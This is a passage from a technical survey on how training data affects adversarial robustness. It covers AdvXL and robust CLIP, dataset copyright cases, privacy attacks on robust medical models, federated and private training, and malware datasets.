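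One attack step in pre-training gave the same robust accuracy as three, with half the computation. The fine-tuning stage, which used full-size images and three attack steps, mattered much more. Without it, robust accuracy was only 39.3%.

In the largest runs, the network made about four passes through the 1.3 billion images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 5.12 billion images processed. It then processed 38.4 million at 224 by 224 and 6.4 million at 336 by 336. The biggest network still took 12 times as much computing as the best earlier network. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much.

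### Captions in place of labels

Web images have no class labels, but many have captions. AdvXL uses these with the help of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with texts. One network, the image encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. AdvXL keeps an already trained text encoder fixed and trains a new image encoder. For image i in a batch, the probability of choosing the right caption is

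pᵢ = exp(hᵢ·tᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(hᵢ·tⱼ/τ)

where hᵢ is the list for the image, tⱼ is the list for caption j, and τ is a number that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is −ln pᵢ, averaged with a matching term for choosing the right image for each caption.

Suppose a batch has three captions and τ is 0.1. An image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.1 to each of the others, which gives the right caption a probability of 79%. An attack then lowers the image's similarity to its own caption to 0.2 and changes the other two to 0.25 and 0.1. The probability falls to 33%, and this part of the loss rises from 0.24 to 1.10. Training adjusts the image encoder so that the altered image matches its own caption again.

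Nobody has to label the web images, and software does most of the curation. DataComp-1B contains 1.3 billion image-text pairs, filtered from 12.8 billion in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION-400M, a smaller collection that Wang, Li and colleagues also used, was filtered automatically for sexual content and for captions that did not fit their images. The training still relied on some human labels, because it included ImageNet.

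### How much of the gain came from data

The table shows results from the 20-step attack for networks of three sizes. ViT-L is larger than ViT-B, and ViT-H is larger still.

| Network | Largest training set | Images processed in pre-training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet (1.28 million) | 256 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet | 256 million | 74.8% | 54.7% |
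| ViT-H | ImageNet | 256 million | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K (13 million) | 256 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 79.0% | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million) | 2.56 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion) | 5.12 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Only one comparison changes just the data. Training ViT-L on ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet, with the same number of images processed in total, raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points. The network trained on each image about 20 times instead of 200. Tripling the length of training on ImageNet-21K added another 2.2 points. Longer training on ImageNet alone had brought ViT-L diminishing gains, so part of the value of a larger dataset is that it makes longer training worthwhile.

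Robust accuracy rises by 15.7 points between the first and last rows. Enlarging the network from ViT-B to ViT-H on ImageNet accounts for 2.4 of them. The other 13.3 points, about 85%, came from training ViT-H on a thousand times as many different images and processing twenty times as many in total, counting repeats. These results don't show how much of that came from the new images and how much from the longer training. The 85% also depends on measuring the effect of size on ImageNet. Size would probably account for more of the gain if measured with more data, since ViT-H beat ViT-L by only 0.2 points on ImageNet but by 2.2 on ImageNet-21K.

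The best network design also changed with the amount of data. ConvNeXt led the vision transformer by 1.7 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 3.7 points when Wang, Li and colleagues added LAION-400M and used larger versions of both networks.

The final comparison with earlier work used AutoAttack on 5,000 test images. ViT-H reached 69.8% robust accuracy, and ViT-g, which has about a billion weights, reached 71.0%. The extra images also improved robustness to attacks that training had not included. With an ℓ2 budget of 2, ViT-g's robust accuracy was 70.4%, compared with 56.2% for the best earlier network. When the budget limited the sum of all pixel changes, it was 46.7%, compared with 33.8%.

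### Robust vision-language models

AdvXL used captions to train an image classifier. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to train a robust version of CLIP itself, which can classify images into any list of classes described in words. The earlier methods TeCoA and FARE briefly fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on altered ImageNet images. This takes much less computing than adversarial training from scratch, which often adds five to ten times the computing of CLIP's already demanding pre-training.

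The new model, ΔCLIP, trained on adversarially altered images throughout. It processed 5.12 billion images from DataComp-1B at 112 by 112 pixels with two attack steps, then 512 million at 224 by 224 with three steps, and 128 million at 336 by 336 with four. Half of the captions came from the web, and a model wrote the other half. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI processors. The table compares the models on five datasets, with robust accuracy measured at 4/255 on 1,000 images from each.

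| Test set | OpenAI CLIP, clean | ΔCLIP, clean | TeCoA, robust | FARE, robust | ΔCLIP, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 74.8% | 42.5% | 35.4% | 60.0% |
| ObjectNet (everyday objects) | 71.7% | 63.3% | 13.1% | 9.7% | 42.9% |
| Stanford Cars | 79.4% | 91.7% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 95.1% | 29.7% | 27.2% | 68.0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4% | 37.8% | 6.5% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

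OpenAI's CLIP had a robust accuracy of 0% on all five, despite its 400 million training images. Much of TeCoA's and FARE's robustness was limited to ImageNet, the dataset used for fine-tuning. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models overfitted to ImageNet because it lacks variety. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, since ΔCLIP is also a larger network and had far more adversarial training. But the large difference on Stanford Cars is hard to explain by network size alone. The satellite images are an exception, which shows that a billion web images do not help equally with every subject.

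The benefit extended to LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about images. Under attack at 4/255, LLaVA's accuracy on one set of questions was 0.3% with the ordinary encoder, 31.3% with TeCoA and 59.6% with ΔCLIP. Also training all of LLaVA on altered images raised accuracy at 8/255 from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training failed completely when Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP.

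Few groups can afford to train on billions of images, so others have tried to improve fine-tuning instead. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) uses detailed captions to guide it. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) argues that earlier methods departed too far from CLIP's original data and training objective, and reports that staying closer to both preserves more clean accuracy and makes robustness transfer better. This result and those for ΔCLIP both suggest that the variety of the training images matters. But resistance to small pixel changes may not help with other difficulties. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of its tests with natural variation in images.

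### A comparison of 36 existing models

Training one such network is expensive, so controlled experiments at this scale are rare. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) instead compares 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. It measures each model's attack success rate, the share of images that the model classifies correctly at first but gets wrong after they are altered.

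They used only black-box attacks, which need no access to the model's weights or gradients. These included random changes of colour and brightness, geometric patterns laid over the image, added noise and blur, and artistic versions of familiar objects. Many of the changes are plainly visible, and no budget such as 4/255 limits them. Averaged over six groups of attacks, the results follow

attack success rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

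In the formula, the success rate falls by about 3.2 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of images, from 36% at 1.2 million images to 23% at 22 billion.

However, models trained on more data also tend to have more weights. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the effects of data and weights together, ten times as many images lowered the success rate by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many weights lowered it by 12.5. By this second formula, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers the success rate by about two points. They still consider the first formula informative, because in practice nobody trains a huge model on a small dataset.

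This looks like the opposite of the AdvXL results, where data and longer training mattered much more than network size, but the two studies measure different things. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their networks on gradient attacks and tested them with similar ones, while Zimmerli and colleagues compared mostly ordinary models that also differ in design, training method and data quality. The 0% for OpenAI's CLIP shows that a black-box result may be a poor guide to robustness against gradient attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues leave open whether their trends would hold for such attacks.

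Their other main finding is that curation matters. DINOv2, a family of models from Meta, learned from 142 million curated, unlabeled images, and its largest version had the lowest attack success rate of all, 10.3%. SigLIP models did almost as well but used about 155 times as much data. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the size of their training sets, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to poorly matched or low-quality web data.

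DINOv2's largest version also has over a billion weights, which could explain part of its lead. But its second-largest version came close, with fewer weights than CLIP models trained on up to 2.5 billion images. Curation is a plausible reason, but DINOv2 also learns differently from CLIP, so the comparison can't prove that curation was the cause. Among CLIP models of the same design, those with larger training sets were almost always more robust. This is better evidence that quantity helps, because fewer other things differ between the models.

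### Datasets that companies keep

Google's JFT-300M contains about 300 million images with automatically assigned labels, and the company has never released it. Anyone outside Google who tries to repeat a result based on it has to use other images, and if the outcome differs, they cannot tell whether the data or the method is responsible. If Google publishes the trained network, others can at least attack it and measure its robustness.

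The same problem affects some of the models above. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the 400 million images used to train OpenAI's CLIP as a private dataset, and Meta has not released the 142 million used to train DINOv2. Researchers can download both models, but they cannot train a robust version from scratch on the same images. They also cannot run the natural test of Zimmerli and colleagues' explanation, which would be to remove the curation from DINOv2's data and measure how much robustness the model loses.

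### LAION-5B and DataComp-1B

AdvXL used collections that anyone could obtain at the time. LAION, a non-profit association, published LAION-400M and the later LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion entries, as lists of links and captions. The images stayed on the websites that hosted them.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material, including more than a thousand confirmed images. LAION took down both lists. Unlike 80 Million Tiny Images, which never returned, LAION-5B came back in August 2024 in a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after LAION removed 2,236 links that matched lists of known or suspected material.

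Someone who wants to repeat the LAION-400M experiment can draw 400 million links from Re-LAION-5B, but the images will not be the same. Using an old copy of the original list would be dangerous, because a download program fetches whatever the links still lead to, including illegal images.

The best AdvXL results depend on DataComp-1B, which is also a list of links. Its open licence covers the list, but the copyright in each image stays with its owner. Some of the links stop working every year, so a new download will contain fewer images than the one Wang, Li and colleagues used. This should have little effect on robustness. Across the ViT-H results, robust accuracy rose by about 4.4 points for every tenfold increase in images, including any gain from longer training. On that trend, losing a fifth of the images would lower robust accuracy by less than half a point.

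### Copyright in scraped images

Anyone who trains on these lists has to download the images, and doing so may infringe copyright. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his photographs while building its dataset. LAION had to download and analyse the images to check whether the captions fitted them, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz*.

The appeal court in Hamburg ruled for LAION on 10 December 2025. According to photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026), the court applied two exceptions in German copyright law. One allows text and data mining (automated analysis of works) unless the owner has opted out. The other allows mining for scientific research, which owners cannot opt out of or demand payment for. The picture agency that offered Kneschke's photograph had stated an opt-out, but the court did not consider it machine-readable. The court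 did not decide what form an opt-out would need to take today.

Kneschke appealed to the Federal Court of Justice, whose First Civil Senate heard the case in September 2026, as Janisch reported in *Hat die KI wirklich immer Vorfahrt?*. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), published in late November, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. Until then, the Hamburg ruling offers some support to a German university that downloads DataComp-1B for a robustness experiment. A company without a research purpose would depend more on the general exception and have to respect valid opt-outs, which could remove images from the training set. Because the case is about assembling a dataset, even a final ruling for LAION might not settle every question about training on the images.

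The British case of Getty Images against Stability AI dealt more directly with training but did not settle whether it is lawful. Stability AI makes Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained largely on open collections such as LAION-5B. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that the company did not deny copying Getty's images for training, but Getty dropped its claim over that copying because it could not show that any of it took place in the United Kingdom. Getty has sued separately in the United States, where most of the training happened.

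The High Court then ruled on 4 November 2025 that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because the model had never contained or stored Getty's images, as Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains. The judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in late 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the appeal.

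Wang, Li and colleagues offer the trained AdvXL networks for download under an open licence. As long as the High Court's ruling stands, copyright in the training images is unlikely to prevent anyone in Britain from testing those networks or fine-tuning them on other data. Repeating the training in Britain would mean copying more than a billion images there, and the court did not have to decide whether that is lawful.

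Generated images may be another source of training data. Gowal and colleagues gained little from them on ImageNet, but *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a robust accuracy of 71.54% under AutoAttack. If that was measured at the usual budget of 4/255, it is slightly higher than the best AdvXL result. Whether generated images also avoid the copyright problem depends on the generator. A generator trained only on ImageNet needs no new web images, but one like Stable Diffusion, which was trained on images from LAION-5B, brings back the dispute over that dataset.

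## Medical images under privacy constraints

AdvXL could train on a billion images because anyone could download them. Hospitals also hold enormous numbers of X-rays, scans and tissue slides, but these are patients' records, so a hospital cannot simply add them to a shared collection. Robust training adds to the privacy problem by making it easier to find out whose images a model learned from.

### What the law allows

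In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include the patient's explicit consent and scientific research that EU or national law permits with safeguards. Under the European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025, researchers and companies will also be able to apply to a public body, from March 2029, for a permit to reuse health records, including for training algorithms. They will have to work inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal results. Patients can opt out of this reuse.

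In the United States, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital release identifiable records for research if the patient authorises it in writing or a review board waives that requirement. The rule does not restrict de-identified records. A hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most dates and full-face photographs, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

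### Adversarial training on X-rays and tissue slides

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks*, trained networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert collection. They also used about 2,500 slices from knee MRI scans and 5,400 patches from lung CT scans. The perturbation budget was 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with a disease higher than a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

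Plain adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC for unaltered MRI and CT images, but the loss was smaller for the much larger set of X-rays. Han and colleagues removed most of the remaining loss with dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers rescale the values inside a network according to their average and spread, which differ between original and altered images, so the modified network has separate layers for each. It was as accurate as an ordinary network when it used the layers for originals, but its robustness came from the layers for altered images. These results don't show that one setting provides both accuracy and robustness, which a hospital would need because it doesn't know in advance whether somebody has tampered with a scan.

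Han and colleagues also varied the amount of training data, using 1,910, 19,103 or all 191,027 X-rays. With dual batch normalisation, the AUC for most diseases rose with more images. When the training set grew from 19,103 to 191,027 images, the plain adversarially trained network hardly improved at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or a collapsed lung. Pneumonia remained difficult for both robust networks, perhaps because only 2.4% of CheXpert's images show it, a rate that would put about 46 cases in the smallest training set.

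These AUC values are for unaltered images, and the main test set had only 202 scans. The experiment supports the claim that robust networks need more data to keep their ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't measure how many X-rays a network needs to become robust.

Several of the same researchers later worked on cancer slides. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks to distinguish subtypes of kidney cancer on slides from 897 patients, and subtypes of stomach cancer on slides from 191. They tested each on 249 patients from another hospital. The table shows the AUC before and during a PGD attack with a budget of 0.0015, about a twentieth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

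| Cancer and network | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, unaltered | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.429 | 0.954 | 0.932 |
| Kidney, vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.827 | 0.938 | 0.906 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.000 | 0.754 | 0.595 |

An AUC of zero means that the attack reversed every ranking. Adversarial training did not reduce ordinary accuracy much for either cancer, but it protected the kidney classifier far better than the stomach classifier. The smaller number of stomach patients could explain this difference, but so could the difficulty of the stomach task, since the ordinary stomach classifier was also much less accurate than the kidney one. Dual batch normalisation added no robustness.

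Pre-training on more ordinary images did not help either. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues tested BiT, a network similar to ResNet but larger and pre-trained on more images. After adversarial training, the attack succeeded on 20.4% of kidney image tiles with BiT and 6.7% with ResNet.

Neither group measured how performance under attack changes with the number of patients. That would require training the same network on, for example, 100, 300 and 900 kidney patients and attacking each version.

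### How to detect a training image

A membership inference attack tells whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, membership reveals the diagnosis. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, showed that robust training makes these attacks more successful. Their attack on a robust model works as follows:

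1. Take an image that may have been in the training set, together with its correct label.
2. Use PGD to find a change within the perturbation budget that lowers the model's probability for that label.
3. Give the altered image to the model and note the probability of the correct label.
4. Answer "member" if this probability is above a threshold.

The attack works because training makes the model stable around its training images, and this stability carries over only partly to new ones. An attacker can find a good threshold by training similar "shadow" models on images they choose, since they then know which images each model was trained on. Song and colleagues instead chose the best threshold for each model directly, so their figures are for the worst case.

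Each test used equal numbers of members (examples in the training data) and non-members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time. If 90 of 100 members exceed the threshold but only 50 of 100 non-members do, the attacker is right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%. The table shows the better of two attacks, one using the original image and the other an altered copy. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and the phone data record how people move.

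| Data | Training examples | Inference accuracy, ordinary model | Inference accuracy, robust model | Robust accuracy, training examples | Robust accuracy, test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 57.4% | 75.7% | 96.1% | 46.6% |
| Yale faces | 1,900 | 55.9% | 68.8% | 99.0% | 77.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 57.1% | 64.5% | 96.9% | 68.1% |
| Phone sensors | 7,352 | 55.4% | 60.1% | 92.5% | 73.8% |

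The last two columns account for most of the leakage. Suppose the attacker answers "member" whenever the model still classifies the altered image correctly. On CIFAR-10, this rule is right for 96.1% of members and for the 53.4% of non-members whose altered images the model misclassifies, an average of 74.7%. The same calculation comes within about a percentage point of the measured accuracy for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and the phone data. Only for the faces does it fall short, at 61%.

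Schmidt and colleagues found the same gap between training and test images in their experiments and attributed it to a shortage of data. A hospital with too few images may therefore get a model that is both less robust and less private.

Other experiments by Song and colleagues support this explanation. When they removed individual images and retrained, the robust model's confidence on those images changed more than the ordinary model's. Leakage also grew with the perturbation budget, from 66.5% at 2/255 to 75.7% at 8/255. A network trained with the TRADES loss had almost the same robust test accuracy as the one in the table, 46.5%, but a smaller gap. The attack was right only 67.1% of the time against this network.

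A network can become more robust without leaking more about its training data. Song and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the network to give similar outputs for original and altered images. On the face images, the penalty raised robust test accuracy from 77.6% to 88.5% and lowered membership inference accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%. On Fashion-MNIST, it almost eliminated leakage but reduced clean accuracy by four percentage points.

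Their main CIFAR-10 network fitted nearly every training image, and their work predates Rice and colleagues' paper on early stopping. *Differentially Private and Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* (2024) also links the leakage to robust overfitting. Stopping training earlier might therefore have reduced the leakage.

### Later and stronger tests

An attack's average accuracy can hide a high risk to a few people. An attacker who is right 60% of the time might be slightly better than chance for everyone, or certain about a few people. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures how many members an attack identifies while wrongly naming very few non-members, such as one in a thousand. The paper's attack, LiRA, compares a model's output for a record with the outputs of many models trained with and without that record. At low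 false-positive rates, it was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

Luo and Li (2024), in *DeMem*, used LiRA on adversarially trained networks, each trained on about 30,000 images. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 20.3% of the training images for CIFAR-10 and 67.2% for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10, that is about 6,100 training images correctly identified, with about 30 other images wrongly identified as training images. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many images per class, which may explain why its networks leaked more. Luo and Li report no ordinary networks for comparison, so their results don't show how much of this leakage is due to robust training.

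An attacker can also try to reconstruct training data. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, used an image generator to search for faces that a face-recognition network would assign to a particular person. They then used a separate network to check whether each face resembled that person. For one adversarially trained target network, 43.0% of the reconstructions passed this check when the checking network was trained normally, and 90.1% of the same images passed when it was adversarially trained. Across the defences and training methods they tested, more robust networks generally revealed more about their training data.

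The danger is less clear for X-rays. A typical image of a class in face recognition shows a particular person, because each class is one person. The classes in a diagnostic network are diseases, so the same method might produce only a typical case of pneumonia.

Leakage can also affect a model's legal status. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board wrote that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining those data from it is insignificant. The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks to test against. A hospital might therefore have to treat a robust model as personal data, even though an ordinary model trained on the same scans would count as anonymous.

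### Training without moving the images

Federated learning lets hospitals train a joint model without sharing images. A central server sends every hospital the current model, each hospital trains it on its own images, and the server averages the resulting weights to produce the next version. In federated adversarial training, each hospital also alters its own images to cause model errors and trains on the altered copies.

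Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, were apparently the first to test federated and adversarial training together. They divided three standard datasets equally among 51 participants. They also used FE-MNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 62 classes, where each of 3,500 participants holds only their own images. The table compares federated training with training on pooled data.

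| Dataset | Robust accuracy, pooled | Robust accuracy, federated | Clean accuracy, pooled | Clean accuracy, federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.4% | 69.4% | 89.3% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.6% | 35.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| FE-MNIST | 37.2% | 33.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |

On FE-MNIST, training failed to converge when altered copies made up half or all of each batch. Zizzo and colleagues got it to work by using 10% altered copies for the first 200 rounds and 80% for the next 2,300, though a stronger attack still lowered robust accuracy by a further 10–20%. They found this schedule by repeated trials, which hospitals may be unable to run because nobody can examine all the data.

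A specialist clinic may see mostly severe cases, while a general hospital sees mostly healthy lungs. According to *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023), unbalanced local images produce unbalanced altered copies, which widens the differences between participants. A hospital with few pneumonia cases trains on few altered pneumonia images. Its attacks also target its own version of the model, whereas a real attacker would target the average of all the hospitals' versions.

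Computation is another obstacle, because every participant has to run the attack, and a ten-step attack adds ten forward and ten backward passes to every weight update. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Hong and colleagues on spreading robustness from the few participants who have enough computing power for adversarial training to those who don't. *SAFE* (2026), which applies federated adversarial training to brain-computer interfaces, uses the one-step fast gradient sign method to save computation, although networks can overfit to the alterations this method produces.

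The server also has to rely on updates computed from images it cannot access. Zizzo and colleagues had dishonest participants attack Krum, a defense that accepts only the update most similar to the others. The resulting MNIST model appeared to have a robust accuracy of 82.0%, but this fell to 0.3% when they rescaled the model's scores before running the test attack.

These experiments don't include medical images, and they compare federated training with training on pooled data rather than with one participant training alone. A hospital deciding whether to join needs the comparison with training alone, since pooling isn't available. Federated training also doesn't protect against membership inference on the finished model, because that attack doesn't require access to the hospitals' files.

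### Adding noise to the updates

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^p · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The privacy parameter p is usually written ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. A smaller p gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If p is 1, any result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a patient's record as without it, apart from δ.

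This also limits membership inference, since S can be the set of models for which the attacker answers "member". If p is 1 and the attack wrongly labels one in a thousand non-members as members, it can find no more than about 0.27% of members. The 20.3% that Luo and Li measured would be impossible with any p below about 5.3.

In medicine, the privacy guarantee has to cover patients rather than images. CheXpert has 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 people, or more than three per person. If the guarantee for one image is p, the guarantee for a patient with three images weakens to 3p. With a p of 1, the limit on how much the data can change the probability of any training result rises from a factor of 2.7 for one image to about 20 for all three.

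The standard method, DP-SGD, calculates each image's contribution to an update separately, reduces any contribution above a fixed size and adds random noise to the total. Adversarial training strengthens the influence of individual images, which DP-SGD is designed to limit. As *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) explains, the altered copies used in adversarial training also increase the time and memory needed and complicate the calculation of p.

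When Luo and Li added DP-SGD to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.3% to 38.6% and robust accuracy from 36.0% to 23.9%. The standard deviation of the noise was only a twentieth of the largest contribution allowed, so the formal privacy guarantee must have been very weak.

Better training settings might reduce this loss. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) cites Zhang and Bu's finding that private adversarial training works best with low learning rates and tight limits on each image's contribution. Luo and Li's limit of 10 was probably too loose by that standard.

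Researchers disagree about whether private training without adversarial examples harms robustness. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that private models may be easier to attack, and that ordinary tests can miss this weakness because they rely on gradients that are unhelpful in these models. A theoretical analysis in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) suggests that the noise added for privacy can reduce robustness. But *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports that private models were sometimes more robust than ordinary ones when their settings were chosen for robustness rather than accuracy. Because robustness depends heavily on these settings, a hospital would have to test its own model with attacks that don't rely on the model's gradients.

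Luo and Li propose a less demanding remedy that penalises differences in loss between images, because networks tend to memorise images with unusually high losses. On CIFAR-10, the penalty reduced the share of members that LiRA found from 20.3% to 12.4%, while robust accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. That share would still be large if the members were patients, and unlike differential privacy, the penalty provides no guarantee against other attacks.

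### Synthetic patients

Generated scans could supplement real ones, as generated photographs do for CIFAR-10. *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays* (2024) added images from a diffusion model to four collections of real X-rays. The largest gain was 0.15 in F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. The tests measured ordinary performance, so it is unknown whether the synthetic X-rays would also improve robustness.

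Realistic synthetic images may not fill the gaps in a hospital's training data. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) says that most generators aim for realism without controlling which clinical findings appear, so they can add visual variety without adding new combinations of findings. A hospital that has no X-rays showing both pneumonia and a collapsed lung might generate thousands of images and still have none. The hospital would also need permission to train the generator on real patients' scans, and would have to check that the generator doesn't reproduce them.

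## Malware detectors and software that cannot be shared

Privacy law makes it hard for hospitals to pool their scans, but in malware detection the main legal obstacle is copyright on the harmless files. Researchers can share malicious programs with each other but usually not the commercial software that a detector must learn to recognize as harmless. This matters especially for robust training, because making a realistic altered copy of a program requires the original.

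### Why harmless files are hard to get

VirusShare, a public archive, offers more than 41 million malicious files but no benign ones. Software companies might sue over unauthorised copying of their programs, whereas malware authors are unlikely to. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) lists copyright as an obstacle to a public dataset, along with the cost of labelling and the risk of giving live malware to people who don't know how to handle it safely. VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with about 70 antivirus products, sells access to both malicious and benign files but forbids its customers to pass them on.

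Researchers without a subscription often take benign files from their own machines. For example, *RS-Del* (2023) describes extracting programs from a virtual machine and assuming they were benign. Such collections can lack variety. An earlier classifier from Adobe was trained on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 benign ones. Most of the benign files were parts of Windows, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish Windows files from all others. When Anderson and Roth tried it on their own test files, it raised very many false alarms and missed much of the malware.

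### Three public datasets

EMBER, which the security company Endgame released in 2018, avoids the copyright problem by describing files without including them. Each entry lists features of one Windows program, such as its size, the system functions it uses and how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The entry also includes a hash, a short code that identifies the file but cannot be turned back into it. Anyone with suitable access to VirusTotal can use the hashes to download the original files. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) reports that the originals for EMBER2018, the second edition, total 1.1 terabytes.

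Harang and Rudd (2020), in *SOREL-20M*, argued that realistic adversarial examples are difficult to produce from features alone. Their dataset, from the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs, includes 9.9 million malicious files, which they disarmed by changing two header fields so that the programs would not run. For the 9.5 million benign files, they released only features because of "potential intellectual property concerns". Other researchers can study the malware directly, but they need benign files from elsewhere to train a detector that reads whole programs. They also can't run a disarmed program to check whether an altered copy still works.

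*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) returned to releasing features and hashes, and added code for downloading the files from VirusTotal. Anderson and Roth, who also worked on this edition, write that they are "still legally unable to provide benign files".

| | EMBER | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of publication | 2018 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Programs and documents described | 1.1 million | nearly 20 million | 3.2 million |
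| Period of collection | 2017 | January 2017 to April 2019 | September 2023 to December 2024 |
| Malicious files released | none | 9.9 million, disarmed | none |
| Benign files released | none | none | none |

### Labels from antivirus companies

Deciding whether a program is malicious can take even an expert far longer than labelling a photograph, so all three datasets rely at least partly on the judgement of antivirus companies. EMBER counts a file as benign if no product on VirusTotal flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. VirusTotal restricts publication of the individual companies' verdicts, so EMBER gives only the overall label.

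This rule favours files that are easy to classify. A basic classifier reached an AUC above 0.999 on EMBER, which left little room to compare better methods. Joyce and colleagues count a file as malicious if at least five products flag it. The products must come from companies with no known relationship, because one company may license another's software and repeat its verdict. They also look up every file again at least 90 days after it first appeared. A file counts as benign only if no product flags it in a scan at least 30 days after that date.

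The later scans revealed 6,315 malicious files that every product had missed at first. A standard classifier's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.954 on these files, so it was about fifteen times as likely to rank a malicious file below a benign one. The method cannot correct every mistake, because malware that no product ever detects is still labeled benign.

### Why features are not enough

Changing a single byte of a program without regard to the rest will probably break it, whereas a photograph is still usable after a slight change to any pixel. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that most robustness guarantees assume a small change and so don't apply to malware, where a change that keeps the program working can be of any size.

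An attack on EMBER's features might call for fewer bytes of one value while the file's size and the functions it uses stay the same. There may be no working program with that combination. The features also don't record which bytes can be safely replaced. Real changes to a file also have side effects, since adding data changes its size and several byte counts at once. Park (2020) notes in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers* that many published attacks produce a list of features but no program.

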